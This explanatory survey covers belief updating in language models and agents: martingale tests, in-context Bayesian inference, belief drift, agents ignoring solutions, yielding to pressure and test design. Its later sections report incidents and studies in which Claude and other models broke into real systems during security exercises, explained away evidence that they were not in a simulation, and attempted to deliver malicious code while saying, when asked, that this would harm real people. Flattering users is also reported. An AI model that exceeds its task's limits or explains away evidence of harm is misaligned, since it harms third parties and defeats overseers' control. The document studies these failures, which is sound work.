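The slope M is the Martingale Score. When it is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. When it is negative, credences tend to move back towards the middle.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o also read each step of a model's reasoning and estimated the credence that step expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject.

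| Subject | Average score per reasoning step |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 |

A score of 0.103 means that a credence starting at 0.8 gains about 0.06 in one step relative to one starting at 0.2. Asking the models to think critically made little difference, with an average score of 0.072 against 0.075 for no instruction. He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. None of the 18 debate scores in forecasting differed significantly from zero, but several did in the other two subjects.

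Higher scores went with worse forecasts. At a score of 0, the models did slightly better than answering 50% to every question, and at 0.04 they did worse. He et al. describe entrenchment as the cause, but their evidence is mainly a correlation across experimental conditions, and they did not establish the same link for paper acceptance.

The score can also be positive when an agent updates correctly. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time, then learns the outcomes. Its average credence rises to 0.8 in the first group and falls to 0.2 in the second, so its score is 2. The model responded correctly to the evidence, but its starting credences were too close to 0.5. A model that words its first thoughts cautiously and its conclusion firmly would also get a positive score, even if its view never changed. The score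 is a useful warning, but an evaluator needs to check whether the starting credences match how often the events happen before concluding that the updates are wrong.

These models received no new evidence between reasoning steps. Models that receive new data can have the opposite fault. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the Martingale Score and Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement and uncertainty. It finds that reasoning models overreact to experimental results, and that the first update seems to overwrite most of the prior. In a test reported in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior dropped to a credence of 0.51 when it saw the evidence in its prompt, whereas combining the same prior and evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74. A model that is stubborn in its own reasoning may therefore not be stubborn about data.

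### The dispute over in-context learning

Researchers have debated whether language models perform Bayesian inference during in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the martingale property. Suppose somebody has drawn three red jellybeans from a bowl of unknown proportions, so the chance that the fourth is red is 4/5. The chance that the fifth is red is also 4/5. An agent that first imagines the fourth bean will give the fifth a 5/6 chance of being red if it imagined red and 4/6 if white, and the weighted average is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5. Imagining a bean provides no information, so it can't change the prediction on average.

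Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that stops a drug trial halfway and has a model generate data for the remaining patients. If the model's predictions drift as it generates the data, the conclusion about the drug may depend on the order in which the patients are generated. In experiments on simple artificial data with models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, predictions didn't drift over short sequences but did over longer ones in some settings. They concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

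*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that, in experiments with biased coins, models broadly followed Bayes' rule once they had seen enough flips, and that most of their errors came from bad priors.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test, because putting the same examples in a different order changes their predictions. They ask how much worse this makes the predictions. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 with the examples in one order and 0.4 in another. The average of the two predictions is exactly right, but either one alone has an expected surprisal about 0.03 bits higher than the correct probability would give. Chlon and colleagues prove that the excess for a single order is always the sum of the error of the averaged prediction and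 the extra surprisal from not averaging.

They measured the total for two versions of Qwen 2.5, after mixing in a 1% uniform guess to prevent probabilities of zero. After 256 coin flips, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. A Bayesian who has seen n flips loses about 0.72/n bits per prediction from not knowing the coin's exact bias, which is 0.003 bits after 256 flips. Both models' predictions are good, but the smaller model predicts only about as well as a Bayesian who has seen 30 flips, and the larger about as well as one who has seen 50.

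Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that how closely a model follows Bayes' rule depends on how it receives its evidence. Some ways of presenting it led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led to what looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often gave better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own probabilities, so Chen and colleagues infer that those probabilities were wrong. Slower updating helped with the stuck alarm for the same reason.

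The disagreement is therefore partly about what "Bayesian" means. Current evidence rules out the view that language models perform exact Bayesian inference from examples in a prompt, but supports the view that they approximate it fairly well in simple cases. Chen and colleagues' result matters more for choosing a model, because it means that more Bayesian updates can lead to worse decisions if the likelihoods are bad.

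### Belief drift and a remedy

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied Falck and colleagues' test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question many times in a row, with the model's earlier answers visible each time. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't change on average. Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

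Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to collect a few separate answers to the question and put them in the prompt as "seeds", which gives the model a rough indication of its uncertainty. The other was further training that moves the model's early probabilities towards its later, more stable ones. Both reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most.

| Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | Calibration error |
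|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Additional training, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Using five seeds without the training reduced the drift but made calibration much worse than for a direct answer. Adding the training made it better. On another benchmark, training with a single seed left calibration worse than for a direct answer.

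These mixed results aren't surprising, because a model can satisfy the martingale property however inaccurate its beliefs are. For example, a model that answers "A" to every question with complete certainty never drifts. The additional training also doesn't use the correct answers, so it can make a wrong belief more stable.

### Updates that shrink as a game goes on

Sobotka and colleagues tested how models update over a longer interaction. In their simplest game, the model plays repeatedly against an opponent who may be one of two types. If one type chooses action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, the model should double its odds on the first type each time the opponent chooses A.

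Sobotka and colleagues compared the actual changes in log odds with the correct ones, using both the probes' readings and the models' statements. They calculated the correlation, known as the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, and the slope. The slope is needed because a model whose updates were always half the right size would still have a perfect correlation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which introduced the coefficient, reports that larger models have higher coefficients.

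The updates read from Llama 3.1 70B's activations were about the right size early in the game, with a slope near 1, but the slope fell below 1 in later rounds. A slope of 0.5 would mean that seeing A multiplied the odds by 1.41 instead of 2, as a tempered posterior with η = 0.5 would. The correlation for internal beliefs also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in the other two games. The updates in the models' stated credences started out less accurate and also got worse.

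One possible reason for the decline is that the models remember the middle rounds less well. In round 15, the probes easily recovered the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama's activations, but had more difficulty with those from the middle rounds. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that written reasoning would help, though they tested at most 20 steps. An evaluator who tests only the first few updates will miss the decline.

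Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* describes another poker experiment, in which Llama 3.1 70B took too little account of its opponent's actions. Its credences were closer to a posterior calculated from the cards alone than to one that also used the betting. The difference was small but consistent over 1,084 credences. Sobotka and colleagues also found that models often fail to act on what they have inferred, which is a separate fault from updating badly.

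### Bayesian teaching and external belief-tracking

The two main ways to improve a model's updating are to train the model and to have ordinary software do the updating.

Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that, over several rounds of interaction, language models didn't update their beliefs about a user's preferences as Bayes' rule requires. Their method, Bayesian teaching, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, trains a model to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. That reasoner is uncertain and sometimes wrong early in a conversation, when there is little evidence, so the model has a chance to learn how confident to be as well as what to answer. The method needs training tasks for which somebody can calculate the ideal predictions. If the calculation uses unrealistic likelihoods, the model will learn those too.

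*BED-LLM* (2025), by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, is a prominent example of external tracking. They found that even GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became overconfident too soon, and that both problems grew as the conversation went on. In Twenty Questions, their system therefore gives the model only small jobs:

1. The model proposes possible animals, and the system removes those that don't fit the answers so far.
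2. The system gives the remaining animals equal credence.
3. The model proposes questions and estimates how likely each animal is to produce a "yes".
4. The system calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.

With eight animals left and reliable answers, a question that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that singles out one animal yields only 0.54 bits. Choudhury and colleagues report substantial improvements over simply prompting a model to play.

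Stronger models may no longer need this much help. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt that told a reasoning model to carry out the whole procedure. With three recent open models, the prompt did as well as BED-LLM and sometimes better. This is good evidence for Twenty Questions, but the game involves a familiar subject (animals), has nearly always reliable answers, and lasts at most 20 questions. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) finds that written reasoning greatly improves how models draw conclusions but only modestly improves how they choose what to observe. Help with choosing questions may therefore still be worthwhile in harder settings.

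Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit record of the agent's credences. This record would prevent the contradictions they found between separate chats, and people could inspect it. For now, it is sensible to have a strong reasoning model propose hypotheses and likelihoods, have code do the arithmetic, and store the result outside the chat.

### Hypotheses that aren't on the list

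All these tests take the set of possible answers as given. In the small ProteinWorld example, suppose the measurement had been 10 instead of −1.47. That value is about ten standard deviations from the average for the second class and even less likely for the others. The correct posterior, as the test defines it, would put practically all the credence on the second class. A model that replied that the protein was probably none of the four, or that the instrument was broken, would score badly even though its answer was more sensible.

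Twenty Questions is closer to an open-ended problem, because the model adds new animals to its list after each answer. Filbry and colleagues point out that this departs from strict Bayesian updating, which can't add hypotheses. But they calculate the posterior over the model's own list and give every animal on it the same prior. The test can therefore show whether the model weighs the listed animals consistently, but not whether it gave a new animal the right credence or noticed soon enough that the list was incomplete.

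An agent can pass both coherence and martingale tests without having considered the true explanation. For example, an agent that has never thought of crossed wires can have coherent credences in "faulty" and "sound", with no predictable drift, and still be wrong about why the alarm keeps sounding. To test for this, an evaluator could list possible explanations in the prompt but omit the true one, allow "none of these" as an answer, and ask the model to predict each observation before it arrives. A model that keeps choosing confidently from the list while its predictions keep turning out wrong has failed to detect that the list is incomplete.

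## Testing whether agents act on surprising observations

An agent can observe something that should change its plan and carry on anyway. Tests of stated posteriors don't detect this failure, because the evaluator gives the model the evidence and asks for a conclusion. Suppose the monitoring agent keeps receiving alarms from one machine, and the maintenance log has a line about crossed wires in that machine's sensor. The agent has to complete four steps to respond well.

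1. It meets the observation, by opening the log.
2. It notices that the observation matters, by connecting the wires with the alarms.
3. It changes its belief, by lowering its credence in a fault.
4. It changes its action, by ordering a new sensor instead of a repair.

If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the previous step has succeeded, the agent acts on only 41% of such observations. A test that records only the outcome can't show which step failed, and the remedy depends on the step. For example, a better search tool won't help an agent that reads the line and ignores it.

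### Solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's working environment. For the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and the real software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file in the agent's directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage email and calendars in simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted a solution as used if the agent issued any command that referred to it, even just to read it.

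| Benchmark | Runs in which agents came across the solution | Runs in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The agents ran on three open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning. Renaming the file made little difference, even when the new name was an instruction to read it first.

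To find out why agents did not use the solutions, the experimenters had a language model classify what each agent wrote in the three turns after discovering one. Combining these classifications with the rates for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench gives this breakdown of 100 runs.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never came across the solution | 19 |
| Came across it but never mentioned it | 22 |
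| Mentioned it but made no plan to look at it | 20 |
| Chose to solve the task independently | 2 |
| Used it | 37 |

Most failures therefore occur after the agent encounters the observation but before it forms any intention to act on it. Engländer and colleagues write that when an agent ignores a solution, its reasoning doesn't mention it. This is nearly true on SWE-Bench, where over 96% of the ignored solutions went unmentioned, but on Terminal-Bench gpt-oss-120b mentioned about half of the solutions it ignored.

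On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it discovered at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. Asking the agent, at the moment of discovery, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised use from 37% to 53% of all runs. Instructing it to find and run the file raised use to 95%, so the agents were able to use what they found.

Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, adding a file editor to one agent's command line cut its use of discovered solutions from about 18% to 9%. Narrow training also lowered use. A model trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of AppWorld runs, compared with 6.3% for a model trained on more varied command-line tasks. The narrowly trained model solved more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt, but the other solved more when each had ten attempts.

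Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents perform best under the settings that make them most curious. That held for the prompts they tried, but not for the file editor, which raised the success rate while making agents less likely to look at what they had found. A designer who chooses tools by success rate alone could make an agent less responsive to surprises without noticing.

### Restraint or inattention

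The classifications give little sign that agents ignored solutions for good reasons, such as to avoid cheating or because a file of unknown origin could contain malicious commands. They include no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents preferred their own approach in at most 5% of the ignored cases. Engländer and colleagues add that agents avoiding a solution deliberately would not start using it when they reason for longer. This is weaker evidence, since more thought could also persuade a wary agent that a file is safe.

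The experiment therefore gives good evidence of inattention, at least as far as agents write down their reasons, but it doesn't show that using the solution was the right response. Arguably, the best response was to report the file to the user and then solve the task without it, yet an agent that did this without opening the file would be counted as ignoring it. A fairer test would specify whether agents may use material they find, and would give them credit for reporting it.

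Reading the file is also a separate decision from running it. Good's theorem implies that an agent can't expect reading to leave it worse off if reading uses no resources and the text only provides information. But text can also steer a language model by giving it instructions, so a careful agent would treat the file as a claim about the task and check it before running anything.

A planted solution does not contradict anything the agent believed. These results therefore concern whether agents notice unexpected opportunities. An agent might respond differently to evidence that its plan is wrong.

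### Sampling and curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents lack curiosity because of how they work. While an agent runs, its language model is a fixed function from the text in its context to probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, changes how the agent samples from those probabilities. So does generating many answers and keeping the best. New observations change the input, but the function stays the same. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

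1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. What it observes during the task improves those predictions.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

For open-ended work they add a fifth, that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate. In their example of an agent studying a new material, a curious agent predicts the result of each possible experiment under every hypothesis, then runs the one that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, whereas a random explorer thinks up varied hypotheses and tests them in any order.

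Engländer and colleagues' results give some support to the distinction. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed how often gpt-oss-120b used the solutions. Repeated attempts helped more. Averaged over tasks, the chance that at least one of ten attempts used the solution was 82.5%. It would have been 99% if every attempt had had the same independent 37% chance, so the agent must have repeatedly overlooked the solution on some tasks.

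The argument from the fixed function would also rule out clear cases of learning, however. The monitoring agent's code is a fixed function from histories to posteriors, yet the agent learns whether the machine is faulty. A network trained on many coins can likewise learn the bias of a new one from its prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether such computation could count as adaptation. Their third and fourth conditions are more useful to an evaluator, because behaviour can reveal whether an agent meets them. The evaluator can offer the agent two actions with equal rewards, only one of which is informative, and later clear the agent's context to see whether it still acts on what it learned.

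### Changes that a user's life implies

Sometimes the observation is a remark in a conversation. For example, a user asks for cycle routes to the office and later mentions moving to another city. The user hasn't withdrawn the earlier request, but a person would stop suggesting those routes.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) summarises a December 2026 study of such cases, which tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were almost always right when users stated outright that a preference had changed, but were right only 2.2 to 13.3% of the time when an event merely implied the change. People were right about these implied changes 93.3% of the time. An AI writes Barlark's articles, and the site warns that it may be wrong, so these figures are worth checking against the data that the researchers released.

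The scores are below chance, which suggests a consistent error. A model that ignores the event keeps the preference the user stated, which is the wrong answer on these items. Neither the length of the conversation nor a shortage of reasoning explained the failures. The researchers also scored the models' written reasoning without knowing the final answers. Some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user but were no more likely than the others to act on it, so they failed at the last of the four steps.

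Presenting the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. One possible explanation is that models treat the user's first statement as a rule of the exercise when the material looks like a test. The conversational version also produced the opposite error, in which models overrode preferences that users had stated explicitly. Part of the gain may therefore come from models revising more readily in general, rather than from better judgment about when to revise.

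### Giving way to pressure

An agent can also abandon a true belief because somebody objects to it. An objection is usually some evidence, so the agent shouldn't ignore it. Suppose an agent is 90% confident of an answer, and users challenge 30% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. After a challenge, its credence should be

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.82

The agent should become less confident but keep its answer. If the user repeats the objection without giving a reason, the repetition adds almost no evidence, just as a stuck alarm adds almost none by continuing to sound.

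Results on this subject go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classify one finding, that models abandon correct answers when challenged, as "expired", meaning that the fitted effect has fallen to a fifth of its original size or less. Individual models may still show it strongly. A related fault, praise that follows the user's own preference, has grown stronger. An evaluator should therefore rerun older tests of yielding on the model in question, and shouldn't take firmness under a direct challenge as a sign that the model resists subtler influence.

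The pressure can also come from an agent's own memory. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines notes that agents keep from harmless earlier interactions, with some notes favouring empathy and others rigour. With empathy notes in memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of users' incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%, and Sonnet 5 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 84% of pairs, up from 53%. Rigour notes led all five models to find flaws in sound arguments far more often. Instructing an agent to be more critical may therefore help it catch real errors but also make it find fault with sound work.

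### Explaining away true observations

Agents sometimes reject accurate evidence about their own situation. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. When the experimenters showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

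The instructions justified a strong prior. Suppose a model is 99% confident that it is in a simulation, then makes three independent observations that are each ten times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. Its credence in a simulation should fall to 91%, then to 50%, then to 9%. If the model explains away each observation and returns to 99% before the next, its credence never falls below 91%. Each judgement looks defensible on its own, even though the three observations together make a simulation unlikely.

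An unreleased research model made a different mistake. After a long time checking whether the internet was real, it concluded that it was using a replica of the whole internet. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real thing, so no check could distinguish them. The choice between the two depends entirely on their priors, and a configuration error is far more probable than a complete copy of the internet. The model eventually recognised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode, it usually continued.

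Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, because the fictional target had the same name. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead.

### Acting against a stated judgement

A second set of incidents helps us examine how agents move from belief to action. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 on a security exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces an investigation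 of that run.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The experimenters took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

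With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the experimenters also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model therefore wasn't simply ignoring its summary, since an explicit prohibition greatly reduced the attacks even though evidence of harm had not.

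An agent that cared about the harm wouldn't have needed to settle whether the maintainer was real. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 if the maintainer is simulated and −100 if the maintainer is real. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the agent's credence that the maintainer is real is below about 1%. A model that considers its target "presumably staged", as Mythos 5 did in one run, is far less confident than that.

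All the models in this experiment except Opus 5.5 (six of seven) often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This is strong evidence that the models' actions did not match their answers, but it does not necessarily show that they acted against a belief they had in mind at the time. A direct question makes a model consider harm, whereas only 11 to 57% of the runs in which models attacked contained any written reasoning about it. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model did not notice that attacking would cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' training in good conduct may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions.

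The reasons that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real also suggest biased updating. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file is little evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

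Other evidence suggests that what models say is not a reliable guide to what they do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that five models' stated preferences predicted the advice they gave, but not how well they performed complex tasks for the organisations they preferred.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task as its reason for stopping, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier.

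Low rates among newer models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so much more often. Those later models may behave better, or they may only have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. This was true, so its attacks don't show a failure to update, although they did break the limits of its task.

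### A test plan that scores both errors

An evaluator needs matched pairs of items that look alike but call for different responses, because an agent could pass every test of resistance to pressure by never revising its beliefs, or every test of responsiveness by always revising them. *HabitusMem* (2026) includes such a pair, in which a user who likes jasmine tea buys more of it either to drink or as a present for a sister. Only the purchase to drink is further evidence of the user's own taste. Matched pairs also work for other kinds of observation.

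| The agent should change its action | The agent should not |
|---|---|
| A user who cycles to work moves to another city | The user's colleague moves to another city |
| A user points out an error in a calculation | A user insists that a correct calculation is wrong, without giving a reason |
| The log reports crossed wires in this machine's sensor | The log reports crossed wires in a different machine's sensor |
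| Evidence shows that a target is outside the exercise | Evidence shows that a target belongs to the exercise |

The evaluator should report missed revisions and unwarranted revisions separately. Overall accuracy depends on the mix of items and can hide a fall in one kind of error that comes with a rise in the other. For example, if 90% of the items call for a revision, an agent that always revises will be right about whether to revise on 90% of them, even though it makes an unwarranted revision on every remaining item.

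| Agent | Missed revisions | Unwarranted revisions | Overall accuracy | 100% minus both error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Always revises | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Before a new prompt | 90% | 5% | 18.5% | 5% |
| After a new prompt | 38% | 57% | 60.1% | 5% |

The new prompt more than triples accuracy, but the agent is no better at telling when to revise. The last column shows this because an agent that responds the same way to both halves of every pair scores zero there.

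A full test would then go as follows.

1. Have people answer every item, and drop those on which they disagree.
2. For each run, record whether the observation entered the agent's context, whether the agent mentioned it, and what the agent did.
3. Ask a separate copy for its credence at the same point, so that the question doesn't prompt the acting copy to reflect.
4. Repeat the items as a test and as ordinary work, with the tools, reasoning budget and stored notes that the agent will have in use.
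5. Let the agent ask the user, but count unnecessary questions. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) has separate labels for failing to ask and asking too much, as well as for relying on an outdated preference and assuming a change that never happened.
6. Record how often the agent suspects a test, and why it stops when it does.

Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If an agent makes no errors in 25 runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without an error.

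The acceptable balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each one does. A shopping assistant that misses a change in a customer's taste makes a useless recommendation, so it can wait for clear evidence before revising its beliefs. An agent with access to other people's computers should stop at the first serious sign that it has gone outside its task, even if most such signs turn out to be false alarms.
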